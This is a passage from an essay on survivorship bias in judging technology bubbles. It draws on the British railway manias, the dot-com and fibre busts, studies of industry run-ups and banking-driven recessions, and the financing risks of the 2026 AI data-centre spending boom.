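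The other two factors are a good story and inexperienced investors to hear it. Human flight made a better story than Bakelite, an early plastic. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public. Inexperienced investors matter especially when they can see the technology at work and think they understand it.

The four factors don't measure how much good a technology does. Insulin did a lot of good without a bubble, so the strength of a boom is poor evidence of the value of what it funds. The factors also make a bubble more likely but don't guarantee one, and the book discusses technologies that should have had bubbles according to this theory but didn't.

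Electric lighting shows how much can depend on the stock market. In April 1879 Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company and rarely traded its shares, and there was no bubble. In London, where small investors could buy shares and had up to two weeks to pay for them, new electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. That May, shares in the company set up to sell Brush's system in Britain lost £600,000 in value in three days. Parliament, helped by the gas companies, then passed a law that slowed the spread of electric light. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, London stayed dark well into the 1890s while New York and Paris had lights.

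Electricity is usually listed among the productive bubbles, yet here the city with the bubble got its electric lights later. This is only one pair of cities, and the gas companies might have got their law even without the bubble. Still, anyone who credits the bubble with the electric light should be able to explain why Cleveland got it sooner without one.

The sample still can't show how often bubbles produce important technologies, and the argument that busts are harmless depends on that rate. Long-wave economists had picked the technologies for their importance, so the sample includes important ones that had no bubble but probably few that turned out not to matter. That makes it good evidence about how often important technologies have bubbles. In the imaginary example above, somebody could learn everything about the 20 beneficial booms and still not know whether there had been 80 others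 or 8.

### Booms that kept going

The usual list can also make booms look too dangerous, at least to investors, because histories of bubbles are unlikely to include booms that never crashed.

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anybody can identify a bubble before it bursts. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tests this by examining every case from 1928 to 2012 in which an American industry's shares gained at least 100 percent in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. Of the 40 cases, 21 were followed by a crash, defined as a fall of 40 percent or more from any point in the following two years, and 19 were not.

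They repeated the exercise with smaller and larger run-ups. The last column shows the share of run-ups after which investors earned at least 40 percent over the next two years, on top of the interest on safe government debt.

| Minimum rise over two years | Number of run-ups | Crashed within two years | Kept booming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% |
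| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% |

An average industry had a 14 percent chance of a crash in any two-year period, so a steep rise does increase the risk, and a larger rise increases it more. But someone who studied only the 21 crashes would think that a doubling always ends badly. Health-care shares had doubled by April 1978 and rose another 70 percent over the next two years. Aircraft makers account for four of the run-ups without a crash. On average, industries that had doubled performed about as well as the market over the next two years. Greenwood and colleagues found a similar crash rate outside the United States, where 53 of 107 doublings ended in a crash.

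These percentages come from a small number of events. Four of the 21 American crashes date from the boom of 1928 and 1929, and another five from 1999 and 2000. The 80 percent figure comes from 15 run-ups, some of which were probably part of the same boom.

The list also contains some obscure crashes. Personal-services companies, which had doubled in value by May 1968, then lost 69 percent, more than the 60 percent software companies lost after 1999. Restaurants and hotels lost 55 percent after doubling in 1972. It would be hard to argue that the restaurant boom was productive. Restaurants weren't a new technology, so it's fair to leave them out of an argument about technology booms, but the 53 percent crash rate includes them and so isn't the rate for technology booms.

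Goetzmann looked at whole national stock markets since 1900 and found far fewer crashes. He writes that "bubbles are booms that went bad", and most of the booms in his data did not go bad. He included markets closed by war or revolution, such as St Petersburg's, and counted those closures as almost total losses. A market doubled in a single year 72 times. In the following year, 6 of the 72 doubled again and only 3 halved (Argentina, Austria and Poland). Five years after the doubling, 15 percent stood at less than half their level at the end of the boom, and about 27 percent had at least doubled again. Of the markets that doubled over three years, about 10 percent had halved five years later, compared with 6 percent of markets in general.

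Some of the gap between 53 percent and these figures arises because a national market is more diversified than one industry, but more of it comes from the definitions. Computer hardware stocks had doubled by March 1999, then rose another 113 percent, and then lost 68 percent. Greenwood and colleagues count that as a crash. But an investor who bought in March 1999 was down only 32 percent two years later (2.13 × 0.32 ≈ 0.68), so by Goetzmann's measure the industry hadn't halved. Goetzmann measures losses from the point when a boom first becomes obvious, which leaves out the losses of people who bought at the top.

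Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the industry study on data from 1871 to 1938 and found 52 doublings and the same flat average afterwards. Their figures for the American market as a whole seem to support the view that busts are recoverable. The record contains nine months in which shares had fallen by half or more over the previous year. The market made back the whole loss within five years in five of those cases, and it did not halve again in any of them.

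They caution that the nine months overlap, so a single disaster can account for several of them, and advise readers to treat odds from such small counts as "anecdote, not evidence". The American market is also a survivor. It came through a civil war and two world wars and grew into the largest in the world, and they note that data from Russia before the revolution would probably support different conclusions about recovery.

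### A bubble that only hindsight can find

Pástor and Veronesi built a model in which most technological revolutions come with a bubble even though every investor behaves rationally. The economy in the model runs on an old technology. Someone invents a new one, and nobody knows whether it is more or less productive. A few small companies try it while everybody watches their results. After eight years, the whole economy permanently adopts the new technology, at a cost of a tenth of its capital, if the results have been good enough to outweigh that cost and the remaining uncertainty. Otherwise, it keeps the old one.

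Good results raise the small companies' expected profits, which pushes their share prices up, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, which pushes prices down. While the technology is a small part of the economy, its failure would hardly affect anybody's total wealth. Once the whole economy depends on it, investors can't diversify the risk away and will hold the shares only at a lower price. The effect on profits is stronger at first, but the effect on risk can outweigh it as adoption approaches, and prices then fall even though the technology is doing well.

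Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 new technologies, and the economy adopted about 2 percent of them. For those adopted, the average ratio of the small companies' share prices to their book value (the capital invested in them) rose steeply and then fell for five years, while for the rest it drifted slightly downwards. An investor could not have predicted the fall, because the pattern appears only after somebody sorts the technologies by whether they succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi call this an "ex post selection bias".

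If the model is right, the usual list can also mislead about cause. A historian who studied only the successes would see a crash before each technology spread and might conclude that the crash helped it spread, whereas in the model the approaching adoption causes the crash. But the model is not evidence that experiments are harmless, because Pástor and Veronesi assume that small-scale trials of a technology cost nothing.

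Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran Pástor and Veronesi's model with its original code and found that the bubble in share prices depends on requiring the economy to decide on one preset date whether to adopt the new technology. Pástor and Veronesi had also solved a version that allows adoption at any time, and reported that their conclusions held. But for that version they had shown only the ratio of price to book value. Gutierrez and Ready looked at the prices and found that they rose steadily until adoption.

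A company's price-to-book ratio can fall while its shareholders get richer. If its share price rises from 300 to 330 while its book value per share rises from 100 to 150, the ratio drops from 3 to 2.2.

The preset date matters because one good result just before it can turn "never adopt" into "adopt now", so all the extra risk arrives at once and prices fall. If the economy can adopt at any time, each good result only brings the expected date a little closer, so the risk builds up gradually and the good news about profits outweighs it. Gutierrez and Ready could produce a bubble in this version only with parameters they consider implausible.

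They also checked the theory against the dot-com crash. Profitability fell along with share prices, whereas under the theory prices should have fallen while profits were still improving. In the AI boom, prices and profitability rose together until at least December 2025, when their data end. They conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, this mechanism is unlikely to be the reason, though it could burst for many other reasons.

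Part of the selection argument still holds despite their challenge. In both versions of the model, the technologies the economy adopts are the ones that kept beating expectations, so their share prices rose along the way. Picking successful technologies with hindsight can therefore explain why the usual list is full of booms, but probably not why it is full of busts.

### The dot-com companies nobody remembers

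People also remember individual booms selectively. In February 2000 the online toy shop eToys had a market value of $7.7 billion, 35 percent more than Toys "R" Us, which took in as much money in one day as eToys had in all of 1999. Thirteen months later eToys shut down. Stories like this can leave the impression that hardly any dot-com companies survived.

The fall in share prices does not show how many dot-coms failed. An index of 400 dot-com companies lost 80 percent of its value in the nine months after March 2000, which is easily misread as four in five companies failing. Goldfarb and Kirsch estimate that entrepreneurs founded about 50,000 dot-coms between 1998 and 2002, so the index covered fewer than 1 percent of them.

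To find out what happened to less famous companies, Kirsch and Goldfarb used preserved business plans to study a random sample of firms that had sought venture capital in 1999. According to an article in strategy+business, 48 percent of these firms survived for at least five years. The same article reports that 55 percent of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces where businesses traded with each other were still active two years after the technology-heavy Nasdaq index hit bottom in September 2002.

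This sample is much better evidence than Amazon's recovery that the dot-com bust was survivable, because the researchers chose the firms without knowing how they would turn out. But it does not show that the survivors were worth what investors had paid for them. A firm that shrinks to three people and a website has survived, though its shareholders may have lost nearly everything. The sample also leaves out firms that never sought venture capital, which may have been more cautious and lasted longer.

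### Where the record starts and stops

Even with a complete list of booms, researchers would have to choose a date on which to judge them. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn’t equate with bubbles* (2026) summarises a study by the bank UBS, which found that American railway shares have beaten the market since 1900. Investors who bought technology shares in March 2000, the worst possible time, would also be ahead of the market by now.

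Both results usefully correct the idea that new technologies are always bad investments. But the railway record starts in 1900, after the manias and after the bankruptcies of the 1890s had wiped out many earlier investors. The result for technology shares covers the sector as a whole, and an investor who put everything into eToys in March 2000 did worse than the market.

Historians of technology have complained about this kind of hindsight for decades. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), David Edgerton argues that histories of technology concentrate on the early days of inventions that later became important, and neglect both the older things most people were using at the time and the many inventions that never caught on. A history of bubbles that goes from canals to railways to the internet similarly leaves out booms in technologies that never caught on.

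Graeme Gooday raised a different difficulty in a 1998 article on histories of technological failure. He argued that whether a machine counts as a failure depends on who is judging, what they expected and when they judge it, as well as on the machine itself. Electric cars were common in American cities around 1900 but had almost disappeared by the 1930s, so a historian writing in 1950 would have had good reason to call them a failure. In the example with 100 booms, the number that "left lasting value" could therefore change even if nobody learned anything new about the booms.

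Commentators have already passed several verdicts on the dot-com boom. Adjusted for inflation, the Nasdaq did not regain its March 2000 peak until January 2018. By then Toys "R" Us had gone bankrupt, partly because of competition from Amazon.

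## What busts cost, measured against a world without them

In June 1866, weeks after the London finance house Overend, Gurney collapsed and set off a panic, somebody signing as "H." wrote to *The Times* in defence of railway speculation. H. argued that even an overpriced railway that ruined its investors left the nation better off. If Parliament restricted such schemes, H. expected, investors would probably put their money into something "less certainly conducive to the general welfare than a railroad" (quoted in Odlyzko 2022, *The railway mania of the 1860s*).

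H. reached the same conclusion as Bezos 159 years earlier, but also asked what would have happened otherwise. Britain had working railways before the first mania, and Belgium's government built a national network without waiting for speculators. It is therefore fairer to compare the manias with a Britain that financed the same technology more steadily. That Britain would have had fewer duplicate lines and no crash, but probably a later network. People who say that Britain got its railways in the end are instead comparing the manias with a Britain that had no railways.

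Compared with a world without it, a mania mostly makes the technology arrive earlier. Suppose a national rail network is worth 5 percent of GDP for every year it runs, and a mania wastes 15 percent of one year's GDP on unneeded lines. The gain exceeds the waste if the mania brings the network forward by more than three years. If the crash costs another 10 percent of GDP, the mania has to bring the network forward by more than five years. The 5 and 10 percent figures are invented, but 15 percent is roughly the waste that the economist Mark Casson's work implies for Britain's network.

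### Three British railway manias

Odlyzko has studied all three manias and reached a different verdict on each. His verdict on the 1860s comes partly from remarks he made to Harford.

| | 1830s | 1840s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested in railways | about £80m | about £160m | about £170m |
| Share of one year's GDP | about 16% | over 25% | nearly 20% |
| Result for investors | Good, for those who persevered | Disastrous | Disastrous |
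| Result for the public | Good | A very useful network | Debatable whether the gains exceeded investors' losses |

Railway investors in the 1830s paid for their shares in instalments. An investor might put down £2 on a £50 share and owe the other £48, which the directors could call for a few pounds at a time as building went on. Share prices fell after 1836, but directors kept making calls. By January 1840 a Bristol and Exeter share on which the holder had paid £40 was worth £15, and some people were paying others to take their shares.

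*This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) shows that investors who held on did well. In early 1843, dividends at 52 established railways were 4.3 percent of the money invested, and by July 1847 they were 7.3 percent. Government bonds yielded 3 percent at the end of 1844. This is the best case for the view that busts are harmless, because both the public and the patient investors gained.

The railway boom of the 1830s also helped to cause the next one. When *The Times* attacked the new and much bigger boom in the autumn of 1845, a defender replied that critics had been just as gloomy ten years earlier about companies that were now "triumphant successes". Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. The 1846 figure was twice the length of the network two years earlier. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts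 the total investment of the 1840s mania at the equivalent of about $4 trillion in the American economy when it was written. Railway spending peaked in 1847 at £44 million, when the government's budget was about £50 million.

Reuters says railway shares fell 85 percent, which looks too high for the market as a whole. The best-known index fell 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, and a newer one fell 66 percent by April 1850. Some companies did worse. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland, which had fallen from £120 to £20 by the time she wrote about them in 1849.

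In *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, Odlyzko (2016) reconstructs what investors at the height of the mania expected Britain to have by 1853.

| | Expected by 1853 | Actual in 1853 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles of railway | 11,500 | 6,805 |
| Capital invested | £265m | £265m |
| Cost per mile | £23,000 | £38,900 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £3,000 | £2,530 |

Odlyzko admits that some of the expected figures are rather arbitrary, but the gap between them and the actual figures is large. Investors put in all the money they had planned to and got about three-fifths of the miles they expected. They lost money on lines that cost far more than the engineers had promised and earned less than the promoters had promised. The unbuilt miles were not the waste, since abandoning a line after the survey and the parliamentary hearings was fairly cheap.

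Historians and economists disagree about how much the crash hurt everyone else. Harford gives the 1840s as an example of a bust that did limited damage because banks had stayed out of the boom. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, writes that the plunge in railway spending pushed Britain into "a nasty recession", and Reuters blames the mania in part for the banking crisis of 1847. Odlyzko's figures suggest that spending fell more slowly than Krugman's word "plunging" implies. Spending in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845, because companies had sunk so much into half-built lines that finishing them for a small return was better than abandoning them. Still, the banking crisis makes the 1840s an awkward example of a bust that did little harm.

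After that, hardly anybody wanted ordinary railway shares. But Parliament generally limited a railway's loans to a quarter of its capital, so investors still trusted railway bonds and preference shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything. In the 1860s lawyers and building contractors found ways round the limits. One was the "Lloyd's bond", a railway's promise to pay for particular goods or services. It didn't legally count as a loan, even though sometimes the goods didn't exist and the railway was really borrowing cash. Ordinary shares fell from 62 percent of the railways' capital in 1850 to 43 percent in 1870, which left a smaller share of capital to absorb losses before they reached the securities investors thought were safe.

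The industry as a whole got through the crashes of 1866 and 1867 without much trouble. Its earnings fell from 4.37 percent of capital in 1865 to 4.01 percent in 1867, then rose to 4.83 percent by 1872. But shareholders and creditors of many companies lost heavily.

### Casson's shorter network

Britain had about 20,000 miles of railway in 1914. Casson designed an alternative network, town by town, that would have given an equivalent service with 13,000 miles. This network was 35 percent shorter, but some places would have needed bigger facilities, so he estimated the saving in construction costs at about 25 percent. Odlyzko multiplies this by total railway investment, which was about 60 percent of a year's GDP by 1913, and estimates that around 15 percent of GDP was wasted. The longer network also cost more to run, but nobody has calculated how much more.

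Engineers at the time made similar guesses. Robert Stephenson, the most eminent railway engineer of the 1840s and 1850s, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that 14 to 18 percent of the cost was wasted. He later raised his estimate to 20 percent and then to about 25.

It's less clear how much of this waste to blame on the manias. Casson thinks Britain could have avoided most of it by giving a government department a stronger planning role in 1845. A review in Railway Gazette describes the network he designed as the most efficient one possible "given what was known at the time". Odlyzko accepts the design but thinks that what people believed in 1845 would have misled the planners too.

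Nearly everyone believed that railways would earn their money by carrying people between big cities, so "direct lines", which ran as straight as possible between cities and missed the towns in between, were fashionable. The prime minister, Robert Peel, was enthusiastic about them. The promoters of the Manchester and Leeds line expected an average trip of 31 miles, but the actual average in 1843 was about 14. The engineer John Hawkshaw, who had seen the importance of local traffic as early as 1838, told a meeting in 1852 that a government plan would have meant "Rigid unbending straight lines", and none of the leading engineers present seems to have objected.

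Planners in 1845 would also have expected traffic on a new line to level off after a year or two, whereas Casson designed for the traffic of 1914. And he used gravity models, which predict the traffic between two places from their populations and the distance between them. A Belgian engineer had discovered these models in the 1840s, but most British observers who heard about them misunderstood them.

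Odlyzko's objection is convincing for the 1840s. Casson's 25 percent measures the gap between the real network and one designed with hindsight, so not all of it can be blamed on the manias. But in the 1860s Parliament was still considering each scheme separately, and Odlyzko himself thinks a more centralised approach that took account of different towns' needs could have produced a better network.

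This complicates Quinn's comparison with the centrally planned networks of Europe. He may well be right that they were better designed, but to show it somebody would have to repeat Casson's exercise for another country, and Odlyzko could find no such study. Odlyzko suggests Belgium, where the government had built and was running 345 miles by the early 1840s, the densest network in the world. Belgium is already good evidence that a country could get railways early without a mania, but it is still unknown whether it got them more cheaply.

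Steadier finance would also have needed somebody willing to provide it. Odlyzko points out that if British investors in the 1860s had been careful enough to foresee their returns, they would have built very little. The country would have had to find another way to pay for its railways, which in Victorian politics could have taken a long time. The break-even calculation above depends on the length of that delay, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

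### Three manias in one industry

If investors learn from busts, British railway investors should have learned an unusual amount. Britain had three railway manias in about thirty years, and many people must have lived through all of them.

Odlyzko traces the railway debacle of the 1840s to the success of the 1830s. Investors had learned from the first mania that sceptics were wrong about railways, and they lost heavily by believing this in the second. They then learned to avoid ordinary shares, but the financiers of the 1860s sold them other securities instead. Both lessons were reasonable given what had just happened, but neither helped investors in the next boom.

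Better lessons might not have prevented overbuilding. Campbell and Turner, in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, argue that established railways promoted new routes in the 1840s to protect their positions against rivals, not because their managers were incompetent. A manager who knew the industry was building too much could still have built for fear that a competitor would take the route.

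The three manias are linked, so they aren't three independent tests, and the 1830s hardly count as a failure. Even so, the manias are evidence against the idea that a painful bust reliably makes investors wiser in the next boom.

### The fibre bust and the bill for 2008

The Nasdaq index lost nearly 80 percent of its value after March 2000. As with the railways, the fall in share prices overstates what society lost. Odlyzko identifies two spending disasters that involved real money. Very roughly, new long-distance fibre networks in the United States cost $100 billion and licences for third-generation mobile phones in Europe cost €100 billion.

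European phone companies bought their licences from governments at auction, so most of that money moved from shareholders and lenders to taxpayers. Digging trenches for fibre across America, by contrast, used up labour and materials. The fibre was laid several years before customers needed it, and building a network early is worth very little if nobody uses it in the meantime. Streaming companies such as Netflix and YouTube did eventually need the capacity.

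The $100 billion wasted on long-distance routes could also have been spent elsewhere. In 2010 Odlyzko cited estimates that rebuilding the country's telecommunications infrastructure with fibre would cost $150 billion to $300 billion, so the wasted money would have covered between a third and two-thirds of the work. A steadier boom might have used some of that money to connect more homes instead.

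Reuters credits the policy response with keeping the recession mild. The Federal Reserve cut short-term interest rates to 1 percent, and the government's budget swung from surplus to deficit, a change of 5.5 percent of GDP. A bust that needs that much help isn't harmless, though the help seems to have worked. Reuters also counts the housing bubble as part of the bust's cost.

There are good reasons to doubt that low interest rates were the main cause of that housing bubble. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2016), in *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences*, cite John Williams's calculation that the interest-rate rises needed to prevent the boom would have done more damage than the Great Recession itself. They warn that such estimates are imprecise, but if it takes such large rises to stop a housing boom, ordinary cuts probably don't do much to start one. Quinn (Financial History, 2021) blames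 governments in several countries that wanted more people to own their homes. House prices also more than trebled between 2002 and 2007 in Northern Ireland, where the Federal Reserve doesn't set interest rates.

Still, the dot-com bust's connection to the 2008 crisis matters even if the bust was only a minor cause. Banking crises since 1970 have cost countries between 15 and 25 percent of a year's GDP. If the response to the bust caused even a tenth of an American loss on that scale, its share would be over $200 billion, or twice the cost of the wasted fibre.

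### Why banks decide the damage

Jordà and colleagues studied recessions in 17 advanced economies since 1870, leaving out 2007 onward so that the Great Recession wouldn't drive the results. They counted a price rise as a bubble if it was unusually large and prices then fell by at least 15 percent. The table shows GDP per person compared with its level when the recession began.

| Kind of recession | After one year | After five years |
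|---|---|---|
| No bubble, average credit growth | −1% | +7% |
| Share-price bubble | −2% | +4% |
| Housing bubble with rapid credit growth | Deeper than a normal recession | Still below the starting level |

The recovery after a share-price bubble was much the same whether credit had grown quickly or slowly beforehand, but credit growth made a large difference after a housing bubble. This is probably because most people borrow to buy a house and few borrow to buy shares.

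Jordà and colleagues found that a recession that coincides with an equity bubble leaves people 3 percentage points poorer after five years than an ordinary recession does, and an ordinary recession is itself worse than none. They call equity bubbles "relatively benign", and Bezos could fairly quote them. Their study can't show that the bubbles caused the difference, since share prices may fall because investors see a recession coming. It also covers only bubbles that coincided with recessions, so it probably makes the average bubble look worse than it is.

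In *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of their history of bubbles, Quinn and Turner (2020) argue that a bubble's damage depends on its size and how central it is to the rest of the economy. A failing company can cause its suppliers to fail, but losses more often spread through banks. Quinn and Turner compare banks to "a combustible oil rig in the middle of a busy town" because so many bank customers have nothing to do with the bubble.

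One example is Shane Filan, a singer in the boy band Westlife, who put his own money into Irish property and borrowed a lot more from banks. He went bankrupt in 2012 owing £18 million. If he had bought the same property without borrowing, only he would have lost money.

Technology booms can spread losses in this way too. The American railroads that brought down Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 had borrowed heavily to build new lines, as EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) recounts, and many went bankrupt when they had more bonds to sell than investors would buy. Their lines were at least as useful as the fibre laid in the 1990s, but the railroads had worse financing and a more severe bust.

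### Losses that national averages hide

A 2 percent fall in GDP per person can mean much larger losses for some people. If the whole loss falls on a tenth of the population, and everyone started with the same income, each person in that tenth loses 20 percent of their income.

Brontë, who had by then made money from *Jane Eyre*, thought herself lucky and wrote that very many others were "deprived almost of their daily bread". Partly paid shares made this worse, because a shareholder could lose the money already invested and still owe further instalments. Somebody who had paid £10 on a £50 share could still owe the other £40, despite the general rule that shareholders can lose only what they have put in.

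People who never bought a share also lose in a bust. Quinn and Turner live in Northern Ireland, where house prices had fallen to less than half their peak by 2012. They describe friends, neighbours and students who had trained as architects, builders, plumbers and lawyers and were now unemployed, in another line of work or looking for jobs overseas. Part of their training was wasted. Public-sector pay and welfare payments later fell for people who had taken no part in the boom. Estimates of lost output leave out most of these losses.

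National economic statistics also have some survivorship bias. When an unemployed plumber emigrates, he drops out of the country's unemployment figures, and its average income may even go up. A country's output can return to its earlier level even if the people who lost their jobs never regain their earlier incomes.

### Would an AI bust be mild?

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had promised to spend more than $3 trillion over the coming years and decades. The figure is Bloomberg's, reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases, such as equipment and energy. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. Meta's is over $800 billion, just under half of it for data-centre leases that have yet to start, with payments spread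 over as long as 30 years.

The $3 trillion includes some spending that isn't for AI, such as some of Meta's consumer hardware and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, but it leaves out existing leases and debts. Committing money is also different from losing it, because most of it may buy things that turn out to be worth having.

Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus what it invests, has already turned negative at Alphabet and Meta because of the spending. Oracle's turned negative first, and the company doesn't expect it to be positive again until 2028, even with suppliers and customers helping to cover the upfront costs.

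Even so, there is a decent case that a bust would be mild, partly because the investment is small relative to the economy. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reports that the big technology companies were expected to spend another $745 billion in 2026. That is between 2 and 2.5 percent of American GDP, about the share of its own GDP that Britain spent on building railways in 1838 and 1839, compared with about 7 percent at the peak in 1847. If the $745 billion suddenly halved, the direct loss of spending would be a little over 1 percent of GDP, similar to the first-year fall in an ordinary recession, and some of it would hit chipmakers abroad.

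Another reason is that Alphabet and Meta are among the most profitable companies in history and can absorb losses that would have put a dot-com start-up out of business. EconoFact describes a version of the bust in which AI companies fail to profit from their products and have to cut back, while the businesses that use AI keep benefiting. This would be close to what Bezos has in mind. If the losses are mostly in share prices, the record that Jordà and colleagues compiled suggests a shallow recession rather than a deep one.

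The case against treating busts as harmless starts with how companies are paying for the boom. *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (Phoenix, 凤凰网, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis of nine technology companies, which found about $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, most of them related to AI. Leases that had not yet started made up $1.2 trillion of that total, roughly four times the figure a year earlier. The Journal's count overlaps heavily with Bloomberg's, so the two can't be added together.

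Meta has agreed to rent the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana for four years from 2029, for about $12.3 billion, and can extend the lease to 20 years. But it has promised to make up bondholders' losses if it leaves before the 20 years are up. Meta thinks it is unlikely to have to pay, so it records no liability for the promise.

The guarantee is partly reassuring because, as long as Meta can pay, its shareholders rather than the lenders bear the loss from an unwanted data centre. But it also makes Meta's finances look more flexible than they are, and it would protect lenders least in a bust severe enough to threaten Meta itself. The historical evidence is little help here because Jordà and colleagues measured bank credit, while much of the borrowing for data centres is in bonds and leases.

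Reported profits also make a spending boom look better than it is, because a company that buys chips spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. Lair (2026), in *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI*, warned in September that the hit to profits was still to come. If chips last five years and buildings last 20, then $100 billion of chips takes $20 billion a year off profits, and $100 billion of buildings takes $5 billion.

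What a bust would leave behind depends on how long the assets last. Unused fibre could stay in the ground until customers turned up. If AI companies build five years too early, the buildings and power supplies will have three-quarters of their useful lives left, but the chips will be nearly worthless. The chips might lose their value sooner or later than that, depending on how fast new ones improve and whether anybody finds a use for the old ones. Buyers at a bankruptcy sale would get the power supplies cheaply but would have to buy new chips.

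The economy also depends on the AI boom more than it did on most past booms. EconoFact cites estimates that AI investment added about one percentage point to American growth in 2025. An analyst quoted by Reuters put the effect at around 3 percent of GDP, including extra spending by people whose shares had risen. According to Reuters, governments also have less room to respond to a bust than in 2000, because the United States already had a large deficit and above-target inflation in 2025.

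A bust confined to the big companies' shareholders would probably look more like 2001 than 2008. It could still leave less of lasting use than the fibre bust did, because so much of the money is going into chips. A much worse outcome is possible if the debt is held by lenders that can't absorb the losses. The companies' accounts are a poor guide to that risk, because they show how much the companies owe as tenants but not which banks, insurers and pension funds have lent to their landlords.

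## When failures teach and when they do not

Defenders of booms say that a bust leaves behind lessons as well as assets. Unlike fibre-optic cable, which stays in the ground even if everyone ignores it, a lesson is useful only once somebody learns it.

For a failure to improve the next attempt, people have to notice it and work out what caused it. Their finding has to reach somebody who can act on it, and that person needs a reason to act. The next attempt also has to be similar enough for the finding to apply. If each of these five conditions is met 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of failures will improve the next attempt (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

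### Where lessons go missing

In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA barely investigated. Foam broke off again when Columbia launched the following January, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. The investigating commission conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. NASA could have asked many of the same questions months earlier, but it had counted the Atlantis flight as a success.

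People can also notice a failure and miss its cause. The Space Review describes an Atlas rocket that blew up just after its engines ignited. Before the launch, the people responsible for the pad had decided not to rebuild a separate duct for the turbopump exhaust, which seemed too weak to matter. Rocketdyne, which made the engines, concluded that one or two percent of them would blow up at ignition whatever people did. Anyone who accepted this had no reason to look into the missing duct.

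The causes of business failures are usually harder to find. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, report that 52 percent of the computer start-ups founded in 1983 eventually went public, compared with 18 percent of those founded in 1985. The year mattered so much that a founder from 1985 who blamed her marketing for her company's failure may have been wrong, as may a founder from 1983 who thought his marketing explained his success. Schulze, Barlow and Angus, in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, note that the evidence for learning from failure comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear. They consider it an open question whether organisations learn from innovative experiments, which fail often and for unclear reasons. Most start-ups in a technology boom are experiments of this kind.

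Fear of blame can stop a finding from reaching the people who need it. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, quote Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn. Executives told her that perhaps 2 to 5 percent of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy, but that people treated 70 to 90 percent as if they were. As a result, many failures go unreported. Bankruptcy also makes lessons harder to pass on, because the staff scatter and nobody has much reason to write a report, though some will take what they learned to their next employer.

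Even people who know what went wrong may have no reason to fix it. Edmondson and Anita Tucker studied nurses and concluded that hospitals were not learning from the problems their workers faced every day. A nurse who runs out of clean sheets can borrow some from another ward and return to the patient, but then the next shift runs out too. Victorian railway managers had a stronger reason not to change, because a manager who stopped overbuilding could lose a route to a rival.

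Lessons from a failure sometimes don't apply because the next attempt is too different. The British Psychological Society's *Success Versus Failure* warns that what separates success from failure can change over time, so advice based on past cases goes out of date. Railway investors in the 1840s applied the lessons of the 1830s and found that they no longer held.

Failing many times doesn't necessarily make up for learning little each time. Brink News describes a model of repeated attempts in which the worst learners start from scratch every time, while the best draw on all their past failures. In the model, people below a certain threshold of learning ability do about as well as if they learned nothing. If that is right, the number of failed start-ups is a poor measure of how much people learned from a boom.

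### The bold firms that disappeared

People also try to learn from other people's companies, and the easiest companies to study are the ones that still exist. This leads to survivorship bias about business practices, a problem that Jerker Denrell, a researcher on organisations, calls the "undersampling of failure".

Imagine 100 cautious firms that each earn 5, in any currency, and 100 bold firms that bet everything on one product. Half of the bold firms earn 20, and the other half lose 10 and disappear.

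| | Cautious firms | Bold firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Results | All earn 5 | 50 earn 20, 50 lose 10 |
| Average result of all firms | 5 | 5 |
| Firms that survive | 100 | 50 |
| Average result of survivors | 5 | 20 |

Someone who surveys the 150 surviving firms will conclude that boldness quadruples profits, even though it makes no difference on average. Boldness could even be harmful. If each failed firm had lost 40 instead of 10, the bold firms would have lost 10 on average, but the bold survivors would still show a profit of 20 each.

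Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that survivorship bias makes unreliable, uninformed practices look better than reliable, informed ones, and concentrating a firm's resources look better than spreading them. In both cases, the practice with more variable results looks better because its bad results go unobserved.

Krakovsky (2004) recounts that the idea came to Denrell in a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said these entrepreneurs were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought somebody would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". A founder who gives up early or can't persuade anybody to invest can't lose much.

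Finding the failed firms solves only part of the problem, because people call the same risky decision visionary or reckless depending on how it turned out. Bezos kept going while Amazon's share price fell 95 percent, and he now looks steadfast and was invited to Turin to talk about it. Founders who kept going just as stubbornly until they went bankrupt don't get such invitations.

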